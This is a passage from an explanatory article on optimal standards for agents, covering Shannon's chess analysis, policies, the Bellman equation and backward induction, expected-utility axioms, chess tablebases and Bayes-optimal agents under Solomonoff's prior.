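# Optimal standards for agents: specifying ideal behaviour without computational limits

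## What an optimal standard is

An optimal standard specifies the best behaviour for an agent, which is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Whoever writes such a standard describes what the agent would do in every situation it could meet and judges that behaviour from the outside, without considering whether any machine could compute it. Economists and philosophers have long worked with such ideals under the name "perfect rationality". Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, introduced the term "optimal standard" in *Levels of analysis for thinking about agency*, a post of 26 February 2025 on the forum LessWrong.

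Chess is a familiar case. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used a result from game theory to sort all chess positions into three classes: those where White can force a win, those where Black can, and those where each side can force at least a draw. Every position therefore has a best move. If the player to move has a forced win, any move that keeps the win is best; in a drawn position, any move that keeps the draw is best; in a lost position, all moves are equally good against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Shannon pictured two players of unlimited intellect who look over the pieces and, before making a move, either agree a draw or end the game with one of them resigning. He also imagined a dictionary listing a correct move for every position, but called the design unfeasible. He estimated that there are roughly $10^{43}$ positions, so printing a billion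 entries a second would take more than $10^{26}$ years. The rules of chess nonetheless determine which moves are correct in every position.

### Agents, environments and value

To extend this from chess to agents in general, theorists need terms that do not depend on boards and pieces. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), treat an agent as a physical entity that an observer chooses to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. The agent's actions are considered before what it thinks or whether it thinks, if those are considered at all, so planning and reasoning count only through the actions they lead to.

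Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$. In chess the action is a move and the percept is the sight of the opponent's reply. Many authors split the percept into an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well things are going. The history before step $t$ is everything that has passed between agent and environment so far:

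$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, or a probability to each action. It covers histories that will never come about as well as the one that does, just as the chess dictionary has entries for positions no game will reach. (Russell and Subramanian define their version, the agent function, on past percepts alone. Nothing goes missing, because a deterministic agent's past actions follow from its rule and its past percepts.)

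An environment, $\mu$, is a rule giving the probability of each percept after a history and an action, $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. The world may have a state that the agent cannot fully see, such as one that includes the cards in another player's hand. The definition allows for this because it represents anything hidden as uncertainty about the next percept.

The last piece is value, the expected total reward of a policy in an environment:

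$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps, possibly infinite, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. When $\gamma = 1$ and $m$ is finite, the value is the expected sum of rewards. A policy with the highest value in $\mu$ is an optimal policy for $\mu$, usually written $\pi^*$.

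In a simple example, a slot machine has two buttons and allows two presses. Button A always pays 1. The first press of button B pays 3 or nothing, with even odds, and a second press of B repeats the result of the first. The agent may have to choose at four histories: the empty one at the start, and the three that can follow one press (A paid 1, B paid 3, B paid nothing). With two buttons available at each, there are sixteen deterministic policies. Pressing A twice has a value of 2, and pressing B twice has a value of 3. The best policy presses B first, presses it again if it paid, and otherwise switches to A. Its value is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 3.5$. No fixed sequence of presses does as well, so a policy has to be a rule over histories.

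Half the time, an agent with this policy leaves with 1 when pressing A twice would have brought 2. The policy is still optimal, because "best" means best in expectation, given what the agent could have learnt by the time it chose. Russell and Subramanian state explicitly that perfect rationality does not require omniscience.

Some authors replace reward with utility, a number attached directly to outcomes or states of the world, whether or not the agent receives any signal about it. In *Standard agent properties*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices that involve probabilities. Suppose a player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and must choose between a certain draw and an even gamble between winning and losing. The ranking does not settle the choice, because the choice also depends on how much each result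 is worth. If a win, a draw and a loss score 1, ½ and 0, as in most chess tournaments, the gamble is worth the same on average as the draw. If they score 3, 1 and 0, as in football leagues, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and the draw only 1, so the player should gamble.

So optimal behaviour is undefined until someone fixes the value function. Shannon classifies positions as won, drawn or lost, which makes a forced win in sixty moves as good as mate on the next move. A player who also wants to finish quickly needs a finer value function and a dictionary that lists different moves for many positions.

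### Specification, algorithm and machine

A specification of the best behaviour is different from an algorithm that produces that behaviour and from a machine that runs the algorithm, though discussions of ideal agents tend to confuse the three. The game of Nim, which Shannon discusses alongside chess, illustrates the difference. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and in the usual form of the game whoever takes the last match wins. Perfect play has a short specification: whenever a player can force a win, they make a move that preserves it.

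That sentence doesn't explain how to find the move, but an algorithm does. It writes the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101, with two ones in the left column, one in the middle and two on the right. The middle count is odd, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101 and makes every count even. Shannon reports that engineers had already built a machine that plays Nim perfectly, so Nim has a specification, an algorithm and a machine.

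Perfect play in chess has a precise specification, and an algorithm for it exists in principle (follow every line to the end of the game and work backward), but no machine could finish running it. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's ideal agent for an environment it does not know in advance, also has a precise specification, but no algorithm computes its behaviour exactly.

Russell and Subramanian make the same distinctions formally. The agent function is the mapping from percepts to actions, which they stress is entirely abstract. The agent program implements the function. The architecture is the device that runs the program, and each architecture can run a fixed set of programs. Different programs can implement the same function. For example, a Nim player who consults a printed table and one who counts binary digits have the same agent function if they always make the same moves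 at the same times.

Timing matters because the agent function in this framework records what the agent does at every instant, including doing nothing while it is still thinking. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. They call such a program calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. Its algorithm is correct, but an observer would see a player who makes no move until the clock runs out, which is a very bad policy. Whether a program's behaviour is optimal can therefore depend on the speed of the machine it runs on, even though the specification of optimal behaviour does not refer to any machine.

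In 1982, David Marr, who studied human and machine vision, made a related division between three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. An explanation at the computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output and what procedure turns one into the other. The level of hardware implementation covers how physical parts realise the representation and the procedure. The philosophers William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir defend the separation of these levels in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (2015). They argue that analysis at the computational level shows how a mechanism's wider environment determines which computations it needs to perform.

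### Wyeth's definition

Wyeth describes his optimal-standards level as essentially Marr's computational level, but focused on agents and explicitly allowing standards that are not computable. It specifies what the best performance for an agent looks like from the outside. Two further levels deal with what happens inside the agent. One covers whatever fundamentally drives an agent's thinking, and the other covers the methods that capable agents tend to discover for themselves.

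His examples include chess and AIXI. He considers AIXI about right as a standard for general intelligence, apart from some problems specific to agents that are part of their own environment. (Hutter, who proposed AIXI, is one of his academic advisers.) He also includes a standard for belief, using filtering problems, in which an observer estimates something hidden, such as an aircraft's position, from a stream of noisy measurements. If the observer knows how aircraft move and how the instrument errs, Bayes' rule determines the right probability for each possible position after each reading. Two observers with the same starting assumptions and the same data should reach the same probabilities, however they reason.

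"Optimal standard" is best taken as a convenient label for something Shannon and the decision theorists were already using, and the mathematics does not depend on the label. The term has modest standing. Wyeth says he writes his forum posts partly to change his own mind, and that the discussion afterwards often changes it again. He holds his academic papers to a stricter test.

An optimal standard in Wyeth's sense specifies only an agent's outside behaviour. *Ideal agent*, by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, treats ideal behaviour as relatively easy to define, for instance as attaining the maximum expected utility, and also sets out to define an ideal structure, with parts for values, a model of the world and planning. Dovetail also expects no single ideal agent, since one can ask for the best agent among those that are computable, or among those that run within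 some time limit. Theorists set such limits aside because they want a fixed standard for measuring real agents, and because the computable agents may have no best member, just as there is no largest fraction below pi.

### Ought, is and how to build

An optimal standard is a normative claim about how an agent ought to act, given a particular value and environment. The "ought" is conditional and does not imply approval of the goal. For example, a parent who lets a child win at chess plays badly by Shannon's dictionary but may play perfectly by the measure the parent cares about.

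A good standard can be a poor description of what agents actually do, and their falling short of it does not refute it. Russell and Subramanian recall that economists used perfect rationality as a model of people and firms, which let them prove theorems about markets in equilibrium. Herbert Simon objected that real economic actors have limited time and powers of deliberation. His objection applies to the model as a description of what people do, but leaves open whether a perfectly rational choice would have been better.

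An optimal standard also differs from design advice, and Wyeth treats the gap between them as an open problem. In his series of posts *Meta-theory of rationality*, he asks when a theory of rationality is useful for building agents, for describing them or for becoming a better one, and how closely the three answers should be connected. Chess suggests that the connection can be loose, since a useful part of a program may not resemble the ideal quantity it replaces. Shannon set perfect play aside as impractical and proposed a program that looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position with a rough formula. The formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. Its scores vary more or less continuously, whereas the exact evaluation takes only three values (win, draw or loss). Shannon thought this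 difference was appropriate because a player who can make mistakes finds some winning positions much easier to win than others.

Russell and Subramanian go further and suspect, though they say they have not proved it, that simple designs which would reach the right answer given unlimited time may be poor starting points for agents that have to act under limits. People still disagreed about this in 2026, in the discussion under Wyeth's post *We are confused about agency*. One participant held that maximising expected utility works well as a theory of ideal agents and that no equally clean theory of limited agents need exist. Another replied that a full theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are lifted, and would otherwise probably be wrong. The reply is reasonable, but as the first participant answered, it only gives a condition that a clean theory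 of limited agents would have to meet if one existed.

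## The best policy when the environment is known

Here, an agent knows its environment when it knows the probability of every percept after every history and action, even if it can't predict which percept will occur. For the slot machine with two buttons, we can find the best policy by listing all sixteen and comparing their values, but the number of policies grows too quickly for this to work on longer problems. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, an agent that acts for ten steps may have to choose at any of 349,525 histories, which gives $2^{349{,}525}$ deterministic policies. Backward induction finds the best of them with one comparison at each history.

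### Working backward

Backward induction starts at the last step, where the agent has no later steps to plan for. Suppose one press of the slot machine remains. If the first press was A, pressing A again pays 1 and pressing B pays 1.5 on average, so B is better. If the first press was B and it paid 3, pressing B again pays another 3. If it paid nothing, A is better, because A pays 1 and B pays 0. The best values with one press left are therefore 1.5, 3 and 1.

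At the first press, A yields 1 and leaves a situation worth 1.5, for a total of 2.5. B leads with even odds to $3 + 3$ or $0 + 1$, for an average of 3.5. B is therefore the better first press, and finding this took four comparisons.

For the general case, write $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the highest expected total that any policy can still collect after the history $h_{<t}$, with rewards discounted from step $t$ onward. Then

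$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, V^*_\mu(h_{<t} a_t e_t)\right]$$

with $V^*_\mu = 0$ once the last step is over. This is a form of the Bellman equation. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to act from rewards, also gives the version for a fixed policy, which replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that the policy might take.

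Substituting the equation into itself until the last step $m$ gives the expectimax formula:

$$V^*_\mu = \max_{a_1} \sum_{e_1} \mu(e_1 \mid a_1) \;\cdots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \mu(e_m \mid h_{<m} a_m) \left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

Each maximum is a choice by the agent, and each sum is an average over the percepts the world may produce next. Their order matters because a maximum to the right of a sum is a choice made after seeing the percept, so the agent can pick a different action for each percept.

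To turn the values into a policy, the agent takes at every history an action that reaches the maximum:

$$\pi^*(h_{<t}) \in \arg\max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h_{<t} a)\left[\, r + \gamma\, V^*_\mu(h_{<t} a e)\right]$$

Here $\arg\max$ means the set of actions with the highest value. If several actions tie, the agent may take any of them or choose among them at random. There may therefore be more than one best policy, but all best policies have the same value.

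Choosing the best action at each history also produces the best overall plan. A policy with a higher value from the start would have to do better than $\pi^*$ from some history onward, and working backward has already ruled this out at every history. Conversely, a policy with the best possible value at the start must act optimally at every history it has some chance of reaching, since any improvement there would raise the starting value. Its actions at histories it can never reach don't affect that value, although Leike's definition of an optimal policy covers those histories as well.

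Leike points out that a policy can be ε-optimal (within a margin ε of the best) at the start and stop being so later. For example, a policy that loses 1 unit of value at a history it reaches with probability 0.001 loses only 0.001 when measured from the start.

### When a best policy exists

With finitely many actions and percepts and a last step, backward induction always finds an optimal policy, because at each step at least one of the available actions has the highest expected value. If the agent goes on forever, backward induction has no last step to start from. Leike assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. Under these conditions, a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter guarantees that every environment has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

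Discounting is a large part of why an optimal policy exists. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 459 can contribute at most 1% of the largest possible total, so two policies that agree until then have almost the same value. Some sequence of policies has values that climb toward the upper limit for all policies. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many of these policies agree on it. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. The policy that copies the agreed behaviour at every step reaches the upper limit.

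Without discounting, even a very simple game may have no best policy. Suppose that at each step the agent either waits, which gives no reward, or stops, which ends the game. Stopping at step $t$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $1 - 1/t$ and 0 otherwise. Whichever step the agent plans to stop at, it would do better to wait one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. Policies can achieve values as close to 1 as one likes, but none achieves 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to stop at step 4, for a value of about 0.55.

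An optimal policy may also fail to exist when the other conditions don't hold. Suppose an agent plays a one-step game in which it names any whole number $n$ and wins with probability $1 - 1/n$. There is no best number to name, because a larger one always gives a better chance of winning. If rewards can grow without limit, they may grow faster than discounting shrinks them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Chess, for example, needs no discounting because its games end. When the value of a policy has a finite upper limit that no policy reaches, as in the waiting game, an ε-optimal policy still exists. In that game, an agent that stops at step 101 is within 0.01 of the limit.

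A best policy can exist even when no general method can find it. Leike and Hutter (2015) mention in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact planning is undecidable for a standard class of problems with hidden states.

### What the agent can see

The best value in a known environment also depends on what the agent observes before each choice. Consider an agent that acts twice and does not discount later rewards. Action L gives a reward of 0.3 now and 0.3 at the next step. Action R gives no reward now, and the world is then G with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After R, the agent can "claim", which gives a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, or "retreat", which gives 0.3 in either world.

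If the agent never sees which world it is in, claiming after R yields 0.6 on average and retreating yields 0.3. L also yields 0.6, so L and R tie. If the agent sees the world after choosing R, it can claim in G and retreat in B, which is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$. If it learns before choosing which world R would lead to, it chooses R if that world is G and L if it is B, which raises the value to $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$.

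| When the agent learns the world | Order of operations | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $\max_{a_1} \max_{a_2} \sum_w$ | L, or R and then claim | 0.60 |
| After choosing R | $\max_{a_1} \sum_w \max_{a_2}$ | R, then claim in G and retreat in B | 0.72 |
| Before choosing | $\sum_w \max_{a_1} \max_{a_2}$ | R and then claim if G, L if B | 0.84 |

The payoffs and probabilities are the same in each row, and the agent can compute without limit. Only the position of the sum over worlds, $w$, changes. Moving the sum to the left can never lower the value, because an agent with more information can always ignore the extra information and act as before. Leike proves in general that the best value under uncertainty about the environment is at most the average of the best values the agent could reach if told which environment it was in. Here, an agent that would otherwise see the world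 only after choosing R should be willing to give up to 0.12 of its payoff, the difference between 0.84 and 0.72, to learn the world beforehand.

Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between what someone objectively ought to do, given all the facts, and what they ought to do given their information. Suppose the agent in the middle row chooses R and turns out to be in B. It gets 0.3, when L would have given it 0.6. Objectively it ought to have chosen L, but R was right given what it knew.

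An example by the philosopher Frank Jackson makes it hard to accept that only the objective "ought" is real and that ignorance merely excuses people who get it wrong. A doctor can prescribe drug A, which would partly cure a patient, or drug B or C. She knows that one of B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but not which. Surely she ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that it isn't the objectively best drug. Defenders of the objective "ought" answer that if a better-informed colleague says "you ought to give him C", the colleague seems to be correcting her. But the colleague has also changed what she knows, so a standard that depends on her information would now recommend C too.

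Optimal standards depend on information by construction, because a policy can only respond to the history. The objective version is the special case in which the history already contains every relevant fact. Whichever version is the better account of "ought", it would be a mistake to score an agent in the middle row against 0.84 and count the missing 0.12 as bad judgement, because no policy available to that agent could have achieved it.

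### Why the average

An agent that sees the world after choosing R expects 0.72 from R but might get 0.3, while L gives 0.6 for certain. A cautious agent might prefer L, and it isn't obvious why an agent should choose by the average alone, particularly if it will face the choice only once.

The standard answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities. Textbooks now usually state four axioms:

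- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability, and otherwise Z, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

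The theorem is that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when one can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One finds the utilities by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, a chess player who is indifferent between a certain draw and a one-in-three chance of winning (and otherwise losing) has a utility of ⅓ for the draw. By independence, one can replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

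So the theorem doesn't require the cautious agent to choose R. If the payoffs are sums of money, the agent may prefer the safe option and still satisfy every axiom, because its utility needn't rise in proportion to money. The utilities should already reflect its caution before they are averaged. The theorem also doesn't show that the utility of a whole history is a discounted sum of rewards, which is a further assumption. It fixes the utility scale only up to the choice of zero and unit. Similarly, Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

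Independence is the axiom that people most often reject, and the economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known reason in 1953. In one version of his problem, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. In the first choice, the safe option pays 1 million whatever the ticket, while the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, 5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and 1 million on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. No assignment of utilities to the prizes allows both, because in each choice tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options and so cancel out of the comparison. Allais thought the axiom was at fault, since a guaranteed million may be worth something that a ticket-by-ticket calculation leaves out.

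A good reply is to split the draw into two stages. The first stage reveals whether the ticket is among 12 to 100. If it is, the player collects whatever it pays and has no choice to make. Otherwise, the player chooses between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of 5 million. From that point, Allais's two problems are identical. Someone with the common preferences planned to take the sure million in the first problem and the gamble in the second. But if they now consider only what can still happen, they will choose the same option in both problems and so break one of their plans.

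Backward induction evaluates each choice only by what can still happen. If an agent's preferences violate independence, the method may therefore rule out the plan that looked best at the start. The agent could stick to that plan anyway, and some philosophers think doing so would be perfectly rational. The conflict arguably doesn't prove that rationality requires independence, but an agent that violates independence loses the guarantee that its later choices will agree with its original plan.

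### Chess, solved games and tablebases

Chess avoids many of these difficulties. Both players see the whole board, and there are no dice. The remaining uncertainty is what the opponent will do, and game theorists deal with it by assuming the worst. At the opponent's turns, the calculation takes the minimum value over the possible replies, where expectimax would take an average. Because this calculation uses no probabilities, it needs only a ranking of win, draw and loss.

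This calculation, known as minimax, yields the result that Shannon used to sort positions into won, drawn and lost. That result is usually called Zermelo's theorem, after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published on chess in 1913. The modern proof works backward from finished games, whose outcomes are known. If every move from a position leads to a position with a known outcome, the player to move picks the best one, so the original position has a known outcome too. As long as some rule stops games from going on forever, this reasoning eventually reaches the opening position.

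Shannon put the number of possible games at about $10^{120}$, far above his estimate of $10^{43}$ positions. A table of best moves needs only one entry per position, because different games can lead to the same position and the best move doesn't depend on how the players got there (apart from details such as the right to castle). Even so, nobody has come close to completing such a table. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which measures language models against chess engines, accepts the engines' evaluations as a good heuristic but notes that chess "remains unsolved".

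Some smaller games have been solved. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, and found that perfect play leads to a draw. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computational proof that perfect play in Othello, which has roughly $10^{28}$ positions, also leads to a draw. Takizawa gives one perfect game and reports that if either player departs from it, his software can take the other side and always get at least a draw. Such a solution guarantees the result from the opening position without listing the best move in every position, much as a policy can have the best starting value and still play badly at histories it never reaches.

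Endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Their makers work backward from finished positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) reports that proprietary tables for seven pieces needed more than a hundred terabytes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free seven-piece set, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) adds a large subset of practical eight-piece positions, which takes up about 69 terabytes (63 TiB).

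A tablebase allows a player's moves to be compared with an exact optimum. Anderson and colleagues studied positions with at most six pieces, using 24.6 million instances from amateur games played online and 880,000 from top-level tournaments. They left out lost positions, since no move can make the result worse, and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The results fitted a simple model well, in which a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the top players. Where half the legal moves are blunders, this implies a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. Time pressure may explain some of the gap, since many of the amateur games allowed three minutes a side.

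A player's chance of blundering depended more on the proportion of legal moves that were blunders than on the player's strength. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than weak amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. A raw error rate is therefore a poor measure of skill unless we also know how dangerous the positions were.

Chess programs come much closer to perfection but still make mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a neural network with search, on endings with three and four pieces. With a strong network and 400 simulated lines of play per move, it made no mistakes with three pieces. When each side had a king and a pawn, it made 423 mistakes in 4,733,080 positions, about one in 11,000. Without search, the network made 20,884. In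 one won position, the program chose a move that only draws until it had run about 12,000 simulations, when it switched to a winning move.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared two leading chess programs, with their search switched off, on endings with three to five pieces. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Both programs would make fewer errors with search on. Their error rates also can't be compared directly with the human rates, because the programs played systematically generated positions, while the human rates come from positions in people's own games.

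Even a perfect tablebase rates moves by their result against a perfect opponent. Anderson and colleagues point out that it rates two drawing moves as equal even if one sets the opponent much harder problems. If a player knew how often the opponent made mistakes, expectimax would apply again, and it could even recommend a blunder. Suppose one move secures a draw, worth ½, and another loses against the right reply, but this opponent finds that reply only one time in ten and otherwise loses. The second move is worth 0.9 on average. A player who regularly met the same opponent might know those odds, but a player facing a new opponent would have to infer them from the opponent's moves.

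## The best policy when the environment is unknown

A chess player meeting a new opponent doesn't know how often that opponent makes mistakes, but may know what opponents are like in general. Suppose half of them are strong and find the right reply to a certain risky move nine times in ten, while the other half are weak and find it one time in ten. The chance that the new opponent misses the reply is then $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$. If the opponent misses it, the player has reason to think the opponent is weak, and the chance of a miss in the next game rises to 0.82. The player can plan with these numbers exactly as if facing a single opponent with known habits. Theorists treat any unknown environment the same way. They give weights to the possible environments, average them into one, and find the best policy for the average.

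### Averaging environments

The possible environments form a class, $\mathcal{M}$. The prior gives each environment $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to 1. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$. The mixture, $\xi$, is the weighted average of these probabilities:

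$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The mixture averages the probabilities of whole sequences of percepts. In the chess example, two misses in a row have probability $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of the first miss, gives a probability of 0.82 for a second miss after the first. If the player instead averaged the two kinds of opponent afresh before each game, this probability would stay at 0.5 and the player would never learn anything.

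One can also compute the mixture a step at a time, with weights that change as percepts arrive. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows for sequences without actions that the two forms are equivalent. With actions included, the step-by-step form is

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t), \qquad w(\nu \mid h_{<t} a_t e_t) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}$$

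The second equation is Bayes' rule. An environment gains weight when the percept was more probable under it than under the mixture, and loses weight when it was less probable. A miss therefore raises the weight of the weak opponent from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9$, and the next prediction is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, as before. If the agent receives a percept that was impossible in some environment, that environment's weight falls to zero and stays there. The agent's own actions don't shift the weights, because it would have chosen the same actions after the same history in any environment.

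The mixture gives a probability for every percept after every history and action, so it is an environment by the earlier definition. The Bellman equation therefore applies with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$, and a policy that achieves the resulting optimal value, $V^*_\xi$, is Bayes-optimal for the prior $w$. At the start, a policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the prior: $V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu) V^\pi_\nu$. So no policy has a higher weighted average over the class than the Bayes-optimal one, though another policy may well do better in a particular environment.

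The agent needs no separate learning procedure, since the mixture's conditional probabilities already contain the updated weights. Leike notes that an agent that updates its weights and replans will choose the same actions as one that follows its original plan, as long as its discounting is consistent over time.

### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever 2 always gives 1 in world A and 0 in world B, and each world has a prior probability of 0.5. With one pull left, lever 1 is the better choice, because it gives 0.6 and lever 2 gives 0.5 on average.

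Now suppose two pulls are left and later rewards count in full. If the agent pulls lever 1 first, it learns nothing about lever 2, so the second pull is again worth 0.6 and the total is 1.2. If it pulls lever 2 first, it finds out which world it is in. In world A it pulls lever 2 again and gets 2 in total, while in world B it switches to lever 1 and gets 0.6 in total. The average is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$, so the Bayes-optimal policy tries lever 2 first. This lowers the average reward from the first pull by 0.1 but raises the average from the second pull from 0.6 to 0.8.

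Designers of learning programs often add a rule for exploration, such as picking a random action some fraction of the time. The Bayes-optimal policy has no such rule. Expectimax finds the best second action for each possible first percept, so the value it computes for the first action already includes the benefit of what the agent learns from that percept.

How much the agent should explore depends on the prior and on how much time is left. With $n$ pulls to go, lever 2 is worth trying if the probability of world A is above $3/(2n+3)$. This threshold is 0.6 for one pull, about 0.43 for two, 0.13 for ten and 0.015 for a hundred. Discounting future rewards makes exploration less valuable. With two pulls and even odds, the agent should try lever 2 only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

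An agent that knew the world in advance would average 1.6 over two pulls, so not knowing costs 0.3.

### Where the prior comes from

These answers depend on the prior of 0.5, so it matters where that number comes from. If someone chose between the two worlds by tossing a fair coin, the prior would be uncontroversial because it would describe a real process. Bayes' rule would then follow from the definition of conditional probability.

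Filtering problems are usually like this. A standard example is the Tiger task, which Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, use among others to test learning agents. One of two doors hides a tiger, which costs 100 points, and the other a treasure worth 10. Before opening a door, the agent can pay 1 point to listen, which gives a noisy clue about where the tiger is. Write $b(s)$ for the agent's probability that the hidden state is $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

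$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another, $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state, and $\eta$ scales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum gives the predicted probability of the new state, and multiplying by $O$ corrects that prediction using the observation.

Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and listening points to the correct one 80% of the time. One clue pointing left raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. If the tiger changes doors between clues with probability 0.1, the probability of "left" falls from 0.8 to 0.74 before the second clue, which then raises it only to 0.92. Over many runs of the task, the tiger would be behind a door on about 80% of the occasions when the agent gave that door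 a probability of 0.8, so anyone who reported a different number would be wrong about a frequency, whatever their philosophy of probability.

In many other problems, no known process chose the environment from the possible ones, so the prior has no frequency to match. Hutter's examples are the weather, stock prices and whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Hutter allows one to read $w(\nu)$ as an initial degree of belief, but then two agents with different priors can both be Bayes-optimal and act differently. At the levers with two pulls left, an agent that gives world A a probability of 0.4 stays with lever 1, while one that gives it 0.5 tries lever 2. Both calculated correctly, but the calculation doesn't determine which prior to start from.

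Theorists have tried to reduce this freedom by including almost every possible environment in the class and setting the weights by one general rule.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing coins. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$:

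$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ starts with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum counts each program $p$ only up to the bit at which it has printed all of $x$, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. A particular 20-bit program has weight $2^{-20}$, the probability of producing it by fair coin tosses. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight.

Suppose the data so far consist of "01" repeated fifty times. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints it fifty times and then switches to zeros. Both predict every symbol so far with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The first program has more weight only because the prior favours shorter programs, and the second needs extra bits to specify the number fifty and what comes afterwards.

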